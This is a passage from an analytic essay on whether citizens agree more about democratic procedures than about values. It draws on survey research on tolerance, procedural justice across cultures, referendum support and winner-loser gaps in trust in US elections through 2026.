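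People sometimes acted more democratically than their answers to interviewers suggested. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg concluded that democracy rests more on habits of behaviour than on conscious agreement, a view close to Hampshire's on respect for institutions.

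The political theorist Joseph Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, called the questionnaires used in this research careless and tied to a narrow idea of democracy. His criticism is fair for the question about taxpayers. Someone can think that citizens should have equal influence in general and still make an exception when a vote spends other people's money. Prothro and Grigg thought the contradiction "virtually self-evident", but those voters may have meant the general statement to allow the exception all along. Either way, people who agreed with the general statement disagreed about how to apply it.

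### Procedure and policy in the same survey

In *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, McClosky (1964) found much the same contrast in a national survey. Nearly nine in ten members of the public said they believed in free speech for all, whatever people's views, but about half agreed that a book with wrong political views can't be a good book and doesn't deserve to be published. According to *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, a set of lecture slides on the study, politically active people widely accepted the "rules of the game", while agreement among the general public stayed below the 75 percent that counted as consensus.

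The slides also list one of McClosky's hypotheses, that even politically active people would agree more on procedural questions than on policy. A report that the University of Minnesota's Laboratory for Research in Social Relations (1960) sent to survey participants allows a rough check. The researchers had questionnaires from 3,020 delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions and from 1,444 ordinary supporters of the two parties. They asked about 24 policies, from tariffs to school desegregation, and about four changes to the electoral system: choosing presidential candidates by direct primary, limiting the size of political contributions, regulating party spending more closely, and paying for campaigns with public money.

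The next table, calculated from the published percentages, gives the average gap between Democrats and Republicans in the share who favoured a reform or wanted more of a policy.

| | Four electoral reforms | 24 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Convention delegates | 23.5 points | 23.2 points |
| Ordinary supporters | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |

Delegates of the two parties were as far apart on procedure as on policy. Ordinary supporters were closer together on procedure, but they were close on policy too, and between a sixth and a quarter of them had no opinion on each reform. The table is only suggestive, because it covers just four reforms, three of them about campaign money, and the procedure and policy questions offered different answer choices. The largest gap on procedure was over limiting contributions, which 76 percent of Democratic delegates and 45 percent of Republican delegates favoured.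 Republicans may have expected to lose more from the limits.

Delegates supported procedural rights in general more strongly than the public did, but they were also more divided about particular reforms. On a scale of support that usually ran from 0 to 9, Democratic delegates averaged 6.95 and Republican delegates 6.26, while each party's supporters averaged about 5.3.

Agreement on procedures does not necessarily last longer than agreement on substantive values. Hicks, McKee and Smith (2020), in *Contemporary Views of Liberal Democracy and the 2016 Presidential Election*, repeated McClosky's study with 26 questions in a large American survey in 2016. They found that over the intervening six decades Americans had become more hostile to some procedural rules and more tolerant on racial and ethnic equality, which is a substantive value.

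### Klosko's case for a consensus on procedure

George Klosko's *Democratic Procedures and Liberal Consensus* (2000) makes the most direct case from surveys that people agree about procedure. Klosko objected that philosophers such as Rawls work out what reasonable citizens would accept without checking what actual citizens do accept. He reviewed opinion research and found little support for anything like Rawls's difference principle, but broad support for democratic procedures, which citizens see as a fair way to settle their other disagreements. He concluded that liberal societies should look to these procedures for their moral common ground.

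This is a better argument than a poll in which everybody likes democracy, because Klosko compared procedure with justice. But the two sides of his comparison are not equally detailed. The difference principle specifies which inequalities a society should allow, while "democratic procedures" covers everything from the Swiss referendum to the American Senate. It would be fairer to compare the difference principle with a particular voting rule or division of power between judges and legislators, or to compare democracy in general with something like equal opportunity, which most people also support.

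When procedures and substantive values are compared at the same level of detail, people can agree more about the values. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, who admittedly discussed the question first, agreed far more on a principle for sharing income than the Nuremberg participants did on a voting threshold.

Klosko could reply that general support for democracy has some content because citizens who endorse it have a working system in front of them, whereas "justice" doesn't refer to any system they live under. This may also explain why people put up with results they dislike. But supporting the system doesn't settle what to do when parts of it conflict, as they did over Quebec's notwithstanding clause. People may not even have the same system in mind. *Vote Intent and Conceptions of Democracy* points out that specialists disagree about what democracy refers to, and that people's ideas of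 it may affect which policies they find acceptable.

### Disagreements about facts

The surveys may also make values look more disputed than they are. On one account of American public opinion, most citizens agree about the ends they want on the issues they think most important, but disagree about which policies would achieve them. On this account, each side finds its own factual beliefs so obvious that it mistakenly attributes the other side's position to bad values.

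Suppose everyone in a town wants poor families to earn more, but 60 percent think a higher minimum wage would achieve this and 40 percent think it would put those families out of work. A poll on the minimum wage would find a 60/40 split and a 0.52 chance that two randomly chosen people agree, even though everyone has the same goal. Researchers can test whether a real dispute is like this with a conditional survey, which asks people whether they would still support a policy if they believed it had a specific bad effect. If supporters of a higher minimum wage would abandon it on learning that it destroyed jobs, their disagreement with its opponents is mainly about economics.

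There are two reasons to be cautious about this account. People's beliefs about facts often follow their values, so someone who already dislikes a policy may be quick to believe that it does harm. The account is also about the issues that most people rank highest, which are often economic, and it is harder to think of a fact that would settle a dispute about headscarves.

People can also disagree about procedures because they disagree about facts. Two Canadians may both want to protect minorities but disagree about whether judges or legislators do it better. Vanberg and Buchanan would say that the two share an interest but hold conflicting theories. Researchers who count hidden agreement on values must also look for hidden agreement behind disputes over procedures, which would require conditional surveys about procedures.

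### People who would rather not take part

The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse doubted that people want to act on their views about procedure. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they drew on focus groups and a national Gallup survey to argue that most Americans care little about most policies and don't want to be involved in deciding them. On their account, most Americans instead want to know that the people who decide aren't doing so for their own benefit. They put up with participation mainly as a defence against self-serving politicians, and would prefer a government that works out of sight, like a stealth aircraft.

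In the survey, 86 percent agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action, and 60 percent agreed that compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles. Just under a third thought that government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and about the same share thought it would run better if unelected experts did.

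These answers fit what Tyler found in Chicago, where people judged the police and courts above all by how hard they tried to be fair. Nearly everyone seems to want disinterested deciders, but the figures on business people and experts suggest that people disagree about who is disinterested.

Åsa Bengtsson and Mikko Mattila in Finland and Paul Webb in Britain asked similar questions and found many citizens with such attitudes there too. The main objection, which Michael Neblo and colleagues made in *Who Wants to Deliberate, and Why?* (2010), is that all the statements lean the same way, and someone who is fed up with politicians will readily agree with them. They added statements that lean the other way, for example that officials should debate things thoroughly before making major changes, and large majorities agreed with those as well. The same person can apparently favor both less talk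 and more debate, depending on how the statements are worded.

Neblo and colleagues also invited people to discuss policy online with their member of Congress. Many were willing, and interest was often strongest among those who took little part in ordinary politics. The researchers inferred that many people avoid politics because they dislike its current form, and would take part in a better one. If so, people's answers about how much they want to be involved partly reflect their opinion of existing institutions, and could change if those institutions did.

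### Supporting the procedure that will win

A more damaging possibility is that people choose procedures by their likely results. Hannah Werner tested this with Dutch survey data in *If I'll win it, I want it* (2020). People favoured a referendum on a policy more when they wanted the policy and when they believed that most others did too. In a survey experiment in Germany, Claudia Landwehr and Philipp Harms also found that support for a referendum depended partly on whether people expected the majority to share their view (*Preferences for Referenda*, 2020).

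Both findings apply to part of the support for referendums. Many people favour holding a referendum even when they expect to lose it, so some of them must value the procedure itself. However, even moderate self-interested calculation can make agreement on a procedure misleading. In an invented country where 60 percent want a policy, 40 percent oppose it, and everyone supports a referendum only if they think their side will win, support for the referendum would depend on whether people expect to win, even if none of them value the procedure itself.

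| What people believe about the majority | Support for a referendum |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the true split | 60% |
| 80% of the larger side and 60% of the smaller side think they will win | 72% |
| Both sides are sure they will win | 100% |

In the first row, a vote on the procedure is a vote on the policy. In the last row, everyone agrees on how to decide, but only because 40 percent of them wrongly think most people share their view, and the agreement will end when the votes are counted. People often overestimate how many others think as they do, so some of the procedural agreement in surveys probably rests on the same mistake.

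Self-interest may also affect support for other procedures. In 2023, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues published a survey of 15 European countries on citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public, drawn by lot, discuss an issue and make recommendations. They found more support among people who were hostile to the political elite. These people could be acting out of self-interest, since they have little to lose if power moves elsewhere, or they could object on principle to how politicians behave. Either motive would lead them to support the assemblies, so the survey can't easily separate the two.

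Views on checks and balances also differ between supporters of different politicians. According to the Voter Study Group's *Follow the Leader*, 32 percent of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in the primaries supported a "strong leader" unconstrained by Congress and elections, compared with 20 percent of Hillary Clinton's primary voters. Among those who voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and then for Trump in 2016, it was 45 percent. A single survey can't show whether people picked the candidate because they wanted such a leader or wanted such a leader because they trusted the candidate.

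Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, are better for tracking changes in people's views of procedures. Nils Steiner and Claudia Landwehr used German panel data to study the period around Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. They found that support for direct democracy fell in Germany after the vote, although German procedures had not changed. Some people changed their minds about referendums after seeing an example of what one could produce.

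### Choosing by one standard and judging by another

These findings seem to conflict with Tyler's, since people in his surveys judged authorities more by their behavior than by their decisions. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999), in *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution*, proposed that both findings hold, but at different times. Before a dispute, people pick the procedure they expect to give them the best result. Afterward, they judge it by how they were treated. This builds on work by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, who found that Americans overestimate how much self-interest drives people, themselves included. On this account, people choosing a procedure expect to be happiest if they win, and give too little thought to whether they will be ignored or insulted along the way.

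Tyler and colleagues tested the idea in four studies. In the first, 774 students in Berkeley, Hong Kong and Osnabrück imagined a quarrel with a friend or an acquaintance and rated seven ways of handling it, from giving in to binding arbitration. Then they described a real quarrel and how it had gone. In the second, 346 American and Japanese students did the same, except that the real experience they described was a meeting with a professor. For the third, the researchers used a national survey of Americans who had suffered an injury and might claim compensation. For the fourth, they interviewed 409 employees in Chicago about suing their company.

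The table gives the regression weight of each consideration, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | Result, before | Treatment, before | Result, after | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Students and professors | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Injury claims | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Employees | 0.51 and 0.64 | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

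The pattern is the same in all four studies, and the first two found no difference in the weights between countries. But each study has a weakness. The students imagined one dispute and remembered another. In the study of injury claims, the two considerations together explained only 2 percent of the variation in what people did, their weights before the claim did not differ significantly, and people reported their original hopes from memory. The employees imagined being fired, then said whether a real clash with a supervisor had made them think of going to court, which doesn't measure how anyone judged a court after using it. The first study is the best of the four, and even there people afterwards gave the result about as much weight as their treatment.

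All four are also about personal disputes. Tyler and colleagues conjecture that voters may choose presidents for their policies and then judge them by how they treat citizens. The Swedish experiments on public decisions are evidence against this, perhaps because most people who lose a referendum never meet anyone who could treat them well or badly.

Mediation, in which a third party helps the two sides reach their own settlement, is the best practical example of the mismatch. Field studies had found that people in a dispute are hard to persuade to try mediation but tend to like it once they do. Tyler and colleagues thought this might justify making mediation compulsory. The argument is reasonable for small claims, but for public decisions it leads to the regress, because someone has to choose which procedures everybody must try.

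### Asking the public to pick a procedure

Asking the public to choose a procedure for a disputed issue has drawbacks whether it is done early or late. If people choose once they know the issue and can guess the majority, many will vote for the procedure that favours their side, and the vote will repeat the dispute about values. If they choose before anyone knows what the procedure will decide, they have less reason to choose by the likely result. But they then have to answer in general terms, and Prothro and Grigg found that agreement on general principles disappeared when the questions became specific.

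Researchers might avoid both problems by asking about a specific procedure for many future decisions. For example, they could ask voters whether three-fifths of an assembly drawn by lot should settle the next twenty disputes of a certain type. Voters could not easily work out whom this procedure would favour, and it is detailed enough for them to disagree about. Few surveys include such a question. Many people have never thought about one, so their answers might depend heavily on the wording.

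A majority for the procedure would also be weak evidence of how people will judge it later. They will care whether the people running it listened and were honest, which no ballot can settle in advance, and many will care whether they won. It would help to ask the same people the same question three times: before they know the issues, when they know what most others think, and after the first decision has gone against them. A drop in support between the first and second answers would show how much of it depended on expecting to win.

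## Differences between cultures in what counts as a fair procedure

Tyler found that Americans of different races, incomes and politics judge officials by much the same standards of fairness. But they all lived with American police and courts, which may have taught them those standards. Since the 1970s, psychologists have looked for the same standards in other countries, mostly among university students, and pollsters have surveyed national populations about forms of government.

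### Contests and compromises

Thibaut and Walker repeated their early experiments with students in Western Europe and found only minor differences in which procedures people preferred. Leung and Lind (1986), in *Procedural Justice and Culture*, compared the preferences of American students with those of students in Hong Kong, where they expected people to value harmony more than competition. The Americans preferred adversary procedures, in which the two sides argue against each other, to nonadversary ones, while the Hong Kong students were on the whole indifferent. The Hong Kong students may have liked the chance to put their case in an adversary procedure but disliked the confrontation.

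In later work, Leung found that Hong Kong students leaned more towards mediation than Americans did. To find out why, he, Michael Bond and Shalom Schwartz compared Hong Kong Chinese with Israelis. Differences in values explained little of the difference in which procedures the two groups preferred. Their beliefs about what each procedure would achieve seemed to explain it better. For example, two people may both want to end a quarrel, but one expects mediation to calm it and the other expects it to drag the quarrel out. Evidence about how mediation works might bring them closer to agreement.

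Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994), in *And Justice for All*, asked 309 students at Berkeley to rate seven ways of handling a dispute. African American, Hispanic, Asian American and European American students all liked persuasion and negotiation best, and giving in and binding arbitration least. Ethnic differences were small. In all four groups, the best predictor of whether students would use a procedure was how fair they thought it was, which had almost twice the weight of how much it favoured their side. The students shared a campus, so the study is weak evidence about whole cultures. The result is also less encouraging for public disputes, because millions of people can't negotiate one by one, and a public decision usually resembles arbitration, which the students rated close to the bottom.

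### Fairness in four countries

Three years later, the same researchers compared students across countries in *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997). In the first study, 729 students in Berkeley, Osnabrück and Hong Kong recalled a real dispute and rated how fairly it was resolved and how they were treated. In the second, 181 American and 164 Japanese students rated ways of settling an imagined dispute. The table shows the correlation between each feature and fairness.

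| Feature | US | Germany | Hong Kong | US (imagined) | Japan (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the person and her rights | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| A result that fits the facts | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Trust that others meant well | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Being heard | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

All four features mattered in every country. The only significant difference between countries was that respect counted for more among Americans than among Japanese students. (The article's text gives the Japanese figure as 0.35, but the gap exists with either figure.) Lind and his co-authors had predicted this difference because they theorized that people in more egalitarian societies worry more about whether others accept them as full members.

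Being heard added almost nothing once the researchers had allowed for the other three features. The students seem to have valued a hearing mainly as a sign that others respected them and took them seriously. This still supports Hampshire's claim that people everywhere want both sides heard.

Such similarity can depend on the questions asked. The measure of neutrality originally had two questions, whether the facts were accurately represented and whether the process brought the issues into the open. American and German students tended to answer the two alike. The two answers were less consistent with each other in Hong Kong and Japan, perhaps because people who prefer indirect ways of handling conflict don't think that getting at the facts requires an open argument. The researchers dropped the question about openness so that the measure would mean the same thing everywhere. This was reasonable,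 but it removed the part of neutrality on which the countries seemed to differ, and which had put Hong Kong students off adversary procedures in 1986.

The same students also completed Schwartz's survey of values, which measures how important people consider things like tradition, conformity and power. In the first study, the three countries differed significantly on all ten scales, and in the second, the Americans and Japanese differed on eight. Lind and colleagues concluded that people define a fair procedure in much the same way despite considerable differences in values.

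This is the most direct comparison of values and procedures in the cross-cultural research, but it measured the two differently. For values, the researchers compared how much importance students attached to each one. For procedures, they compared how closely each feature was associated with fairness. When they instead compared how much students had used mediators and arbitrators, the countries differed there too. Hong Kong students used them most and Germans least, and country accounts for about 13 percent of the variation, as calculated from the published test. Hong Kong students also agreed most, and Germans least, that elites should decide what is good for society.

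### Having no say

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used *power distance* to mean how far a culture accepts inequality between people with different amounts of formal power. In *Culture and Procedural Justice*, Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) reasoned that being ignored hurts most where people expect to be consulted. People in their study imagined working for a company in upheaval, under a new manager who either consulted the staff about changes or just announced them. The participants then rated how committed they would feel to the company.

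| Participants | Manager decides alone | Manager consults | Gain from consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (first comparison) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| Americans (second comparison) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexicans | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Consulting people helped in all three countries, and the groups were about equally committed when the manager consulted them. Their commitment differed when the manager decided alone, partly because they had different ideas of what counted as being left out. The Chinese students averaged 2.90 out of 5 when asked whether this manager tried to involve them, compared with 1.60 for the Americans.

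People's own views of authority seem to matter more than their nationality. Brockner and colleagues surveyed 253 employees of a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou. Employees with more say at work tended to be more committed and more satisfied with their jobs if they were less accepting of unequal power (low power distance), but there was no significant link among those who were more accepting of it. Van den Bos, Brockner and van den Oudenalder later found that emphasising high power distance in an experiment weakened people's reactions to being denied a say. All these effects are modest, though. In Brockner's four studies, the interaction between having a say and either culture or power distance explained between 1 and 4 percent of the variation.

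One of the four studies asked students in Osnabrück and Hong Kong about a recent dispute. Its sites and questions match those of the 1997 research so closely that many of the students were probably the same. In the 1997 research, being heard correlated with fairness about equally in the two places, at 0.55 and 0.54. In Brockner's study, being heard correlated with satisfaction at 0.70 in Germany but only 0.50 in Hong Kong, though its measure of being heard included one extra item, about whether the process considered what the student wanted. If that contrast is real, people in two cultures can agree about what makes a process fair and still differ in how much a fair process helps them accept the result.

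### Laws that could not exist, but do

In 1964 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told a story about a king named Rex who keeps failing to make law. In one attempt Rex keeps his rules secret, so nobody can follow them. Fuller drew eight principles from these failures, including that laws must be public and understandable, must not change constantly and must not punish acts that were legal when people did them.

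Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2021), in *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, asked 3,054 people in eleven countries, including Brazil, Cambodia, India, Lithuania and the Netherlands, about these principles. Half said whether there are laws that break each principle, and the other half said whether there could be. People in the first group had an estimated 54 percent chance of saying that actual laws respect a given principle, while those in the second had an 81 percent chance of saying that laws could not break it. The second group therefore mostly denied that laws could do what many in the first group said laws already do.

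The gap was significant in every country, but it was small in India and Britain and large in Brazil and Poland. For a typical principle, two people have a 0.69 chance of agreeing about whether law must follow it and a 0.50 chance of agreeing about whether real laws do.

The paradox partly depends on asking different people the two questions. In an earlier American study, participants who considered both together said the opposite, that laws usually respect the principles but could break them. People asked only about possible laws may picture law as it ought to be. Hannikainen and colleagues tested a version of this explanation, but the gap remained among people who said they hadn't been thinking about what laws should be like. The samples also varied widely, from paid panels to Colombian students earning extra credit.

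None of the eight principles concerns who makes the law. Rex could follow all of them and remain an absolute monarch.

### Elections, experts and strong leaders

For *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (2024), Chu, Williamson and Yeung showed 6,150 people in six countries pairs of imaginary countries and asked which was more democratic. The imaginary countries varied randomly in features such as whether elections were free and whether men and women had equal rights. Free elections raised a country's chance of being picked by an average of 17 percentage points compared with no elections, and strong civil liberties raised it by 16 points. The researchers found little sign that people in Egypt or Thailand had come to see obedience or an unchecked ruler as democratic.

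Some of the features concern procedure and others concern results, so the study also allows a rough comparison of the two. The table shows how much each feature's effect varied among the United States, Italy, Egypt, India, Thailand and Japan.

| Feature | Smallest and largest effect (points) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 13 to 20 | 7 |
| Civil liberties | 13 to 21 | 8 |
| Checks on the leader | 7 to 14 | 7 |
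| Equal rights for men and women | 8 to 19 | 11 |
| Equality between rich and poor | 6 to 14 | 8 |

The countries agreed slightly more about elections and checks on power than about equality. But with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 points, so the difference between 7 and 8 points is not meaningful, and even the 11 points are weak evidence.

Average effects can hide disagreement between individuals, as with the Swedish experiments on referendums. In *Under the Veil of Democracy*, Chapman, Hanson and colleagues found from worldwide survey data that individuals define democracy differently, and that those who define it by elections and liberties support it more. Chu's team found similar averages among young and old, left and right, and people who favoured China or the United States, so any such disagreement does not divide these groups.

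People can also know what makes a country democratic without wanting to live by those standards. In a companion study of the same six countries, Chu and the same co-authors found that many people would give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to become richer.

In 2023, the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries about five ways of governing. These figures show the share of people who called each one good in the median country.

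| Way of governing | Called it good |
|---|---|
| Elected representatives | 77% |
| Citizens voting directly on major issues | 70% |
| Experts | 58% |
| A strong leader, without interference from parliament or courts | 26% |
| The military | 15% |

These shares can't all describe people's first choice. Approving of a procedure is much easier than naming it as the right one. In a country with exactly these figures, at least 35 percent of people would have to approve of both government by elected representatives and government by experts, which give the final decision to different people.

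Countries also differed a lot on whether a strong leader should be able to make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. In a 2017 Pew survey, 55 percent of Indians approved of the idea, compared with 6 percent of Germans. The World Values Survey, which covers more countries, asks instead about a leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. Someone who wants to free an elected president from the courts could therefore say yes to Pew and no to the World Values Survey.

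Religious law divides people even more. In Pew's 2013 report on the world's Muslims, 99 percent of Muslims in Afghanistan, 74 percent in Egypt and 12 percent in Turkey wanted to make Islamic law the official law of their country. Supporters also disagreed about whether it should apply to non-Muslims. An Egyptian can want Islamic law to be the official law and still think that elections make a country democratic, because these are separate questions.

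### Elders, consensus and lots

Surveys ask people about procedures that political scientists already know, but anthropologists have described others. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote in the 1990s about the traditional councils of the Ashanti, in which the heads of lineages, usually senior people, talked with the chief until they reached a consensus. They did not vote, and Wiredu reported that their language had no long-established word for voting. He thought majority rule denied the minority real representation in the decision. In his account, council members had to agree about what to do but could still disagree about what was true or right.

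Wiredu's argument is very close to the hope that people can agree on procedure without agreeing on values. The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze replied that Wiredu had left out why people trusted the councils. In his view, chiefs and elders had authority partly because people shared religious beliefs about their ancestors. If Eze is right, the procedure depended on a substantive agreement that a religiously divided country lacks.

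The anthropologist James Gibbs reported in 1963 that the Kpelle of Liberia had formal courts but took many marital quarrels to a gathering of relatives and neighbours in the complainant's home. Everyone present could ask questions, and whoever was mostly at fault apologised with small gifts. The complainant chose the mediator, usually one of his relatives, which a lawyer would call bias. Gibbs thought these gatherings were better than the courts at keeping couples together, partly because people aired the whole quarrel among those they had to live with.

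Old Order Amish congregations in North America choose their ministers partly by lot. Members, including women, nominate married men, and those with enough nominations each pick up a hymnbook. One of the books contains a slip of paper, and the man who finds it becomes a minister for life. Estlund thought nobody would want to make laws by lottery, but the Amish accept a lottery for choosing ministers because they see the result as God's choice and not as random.

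### Where the agreement stops

In nearly all of this research, people agree about how a decider should behave. They want to be heard and treated with respect by someone who means well and goes by the facts. They disagree about who should decide, as the answers on elites and strong leaders show, and about who has standing. Amish women may nominate a minister but can't become one, and only heads of lineages sat on the Ashanti councils. Even members of the same body can disagree about whether to count votes or keep talking.

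Values vary between countries too, on some questions far more than views about procedures do. In Pew's 2019 survey, 94 percent of Swedes and 7 percent of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. If everyone who didn't say yes is counted as saying no, the chance that a random Swede and a random Nigerian agree about this is 0.12, while the chance that a random German and a random Indian agree about a strong leader is 0.46.

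Each of these pairs comes from near the extremes of its survey, and the choice of question matters as much as it did in Quebec. Whether homosexuality is acceptable is a specific and bitterly disputed question, and the most similar procedural question may be whether clergy should be able to overrule a parliament.

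## Trust in elections and courts among winners and losers

People in most democracies judge their political system partly by whether their own side is in power. Those who voted for the governing party are usually more satisfied with democracy than those who voted against it. Political scientists call this difference in trust or satisfaction the winner-loser gap. In *Losers' Consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson and four colleagues argued that democracy depends on the losers, because an election cannot settle who governs unless they accept the result.

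### Why losers accept defeat

The usual explanation is that losers accept the result because they can hope to win next time. Suppose a party values the present term in government at 1 and each later term a fifth less than the one before. Holding power for good is then worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, and all the terms after the present one are worth 4. A losing party that accepts the result and expects to win half of future elections can expect 0.5 × 4 = 2. Suppose it tries to seize power instead, with a one in ten chance of keeping it for good and no prospects if it fails, and loses 0.2 either way. It can then expect 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

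Accepting defeat is much better for this party. But a party that expects to win only one election in twenty gets 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 from accepting defeat, which is less than 0.3. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lasting minority, the case Buchanan and Tullock set aside, has the least reason to consent.

The calculation also changes if losing does less harm. If courts and guaranteed rights make a term out of power worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the expected value of accepting rises to about 1.6 for the small party. Cohen made a similar point about worship, arguing that people consent more readily to a process that can't take away what matters most to them.

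Evidence across countries gives this some support. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024 and put satisfaction with democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between winners and losers rose from 5.5 points to 10.3. Winners' satisfaction stayed fairly stable on average, while losers' fell.

Dawson then tested two explanations. Declines in democratic institutions, such as free expression and clean elections, accounted for about 27 percent of the growth in the gap. Political polarization accounted for an estimated 17 percent, but the margin of error ran from below zero to 57 percent, so it is unclear whether polarization contributed. Earlier research that Dawson reviews found smaller gaps in countries with proportional elections and in countries where the legislature has more power relative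 to the executive, both of which let losers keep some influence over policy.

A gap of 10 points is fairly small. Most of the surveys offered four answers, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied", so each step is worth about 33 points, and the average winner is less than a third of a step above the average loser. The averages also combine countries with different trends. In Britain, losers have become considerably less satisfied. In the United States, winners and losers have both become less satisfied, and the gap has narrowed slightly.

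### What voters thought before they lost

Winners and losers may already differ in their support for the political system before an election, so in 2011 Peter Esaiasson used election surveys from established democracies that had questioned the same people before and after the result. He found that winners generally became more supportive, while losers usually kept their earlier level of support or also became more supportive.

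Other evidence on timing is mixed. Bäckström, a political scientist, used surveys under way during elections and found that the result had both an immediate effect and a slower one that built up afterwards as voters took cues from politicians. According to *As time goes by the same sentiments apply*, the gap between winners and losers then stays fairly stable until the next election. But in surveys under way in the Netherlands, Norway and Iceland when new governments were announced after very uncertain negotiations, becoming a winner or a loser had no detectable effect on satisfaction with democracy.

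A single survey can be misleading, as an American panel shows. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) reports on 6,175 adults surveyed in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The table shows the share who agreed that American elections are fair.

| | Before the 2024 election | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 28% | 55% | +27 |
| Harris supporters | 82% | 74% | −8 |

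From before the election to after it, winners' trust rose by 35 points relative to losers' trust, mostly because winners became more trusting, as in Esaiasson's surveys. A survey taken only after the election would have suggested the opposite effect, because losers were still 19 points more trusting than winners.

Harris supporters provide a fairly direct test of whether people keep their view of a procedure after it goes against them. Before the election, 82 percent of them thought elections were fair, and 74 percent did afterwards. Even if the other 18 percent had all come to think elections were fair, 56 of those 74 points would be people who had thought so all along. So between 68 and 90 percent of those who had called elections fair still did after losing. Some of them held the view less firmly, however, as the share who strongly agreed fell from 51 to 37 percent.

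### Three American elections

American elections since 2020 are a rough natural experiment, because the winner changed more than the procedure did. The table below shows the share of each party's voters who said that elections across the country were run well. *Voters’ evaluations of the 2024 election process* (Pew Research Center, 2024) gives the 2020 and 2024 figures, and *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) gives the 2026 figures, which cover people who voted in House elections. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen Democratic voter and a randomly chosen Republican voter agree, counting every response other than "well" as "not well".

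| Election | Democratic voters | Republican voters | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Democratic victory | 94% | 21% | 0.24 |
| 2024, Republican victory | 84% | 93% | 0.79 |
| 2026, Democratic victory | 97% | 63% | 0.62 |

The voting procedure changed somewhat, since more people voted by mail in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Trump voters were especially suspicious of mail ballots. But their confidence in the count of in-person votes also rose by 30 points between 2020 and 2024, even though in-person voting had hardly changed.

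Losing alone can't explain the results in the table, because the three losing sides reacted so differently. Their leaders' behaviour probably accounts for much of the difference. Trump spent months claiming that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, while Harris conceded in 2024. Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that Trump said on election night in 2026 that he would accept the results, then asked online a few days later whether anybody believed the election was honest. Republican candidates had also conceded quickly. Lauren Prather, who co-directs an election research centre at the University of California San Diego, pointed out two other differences, that Republican trust had less far to fall and that a large Democratic victory was harder to dispute.

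Winning does not always restore trust. Republicans won the House in 2022, though by less than they had hoped, but the share of their voters who said that elections had been run well was still 43 percentage points lower than the share of Democratic voters who said so.

The San Diego centre also polled Americans before and after the 2026 vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026), the share of Democrats who thought the midterms would be, or had been, free and fair rose from 55 to 93 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 55 to 46 percent. The Democratic rise probably reflects how the election was run as well as who won, because many Democrats had feared that the federal government would seize ballots or send immigration agents to polling places, and neither happened.

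Confidence in elections seems to depend partly on who holds power, even before anyone has voted. Daniller (2026), in *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?*, reports the share of each party that expected a fair and accurate election.

| Survey | President | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 75% | 46% |
| August 2022 | Biden | 46% | 81% |
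| July 2024 | Biden | 47% | 77% |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55% | 58% |

In July 2026, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were confident that the election would be fair. These similar levels of confidence did not amount to agreement, because a randomly chosen Republican and Democrat had a 0.51 chance of giving the same answer, about what chance alone would produce.

Most Republicans and Democrats agree about what a fair election requires. In April 2026, 89 percent of Republicans and 92 percent of Democrats told Pew it was important that no eligible voter be prevented from voting. Asked about preventing ineligible people from voting, 92 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats said it was important. But only 37 percent of Republicans thought American elections achieve this second goal, compared with 79 percent of Democrats. These partisan differences have barely changed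 since 2018, through several changes of power, so they aren't simply a reaction to the latest defeat.

A Republican who thinks that ineligible people voted in 2026 can reject the result while still believing that the candidate with the most legal votes should win, because he thinks that candidate lost. He and his Democratic neighbour share that standard, but it can't settle their dispute about whether officials followed it. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also told the San Diego pollsters that states and local officials, not the federal government, should run elections, though the Republican majority was only 52 percent.

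### Whether fairness makes people obey the Supreme Court

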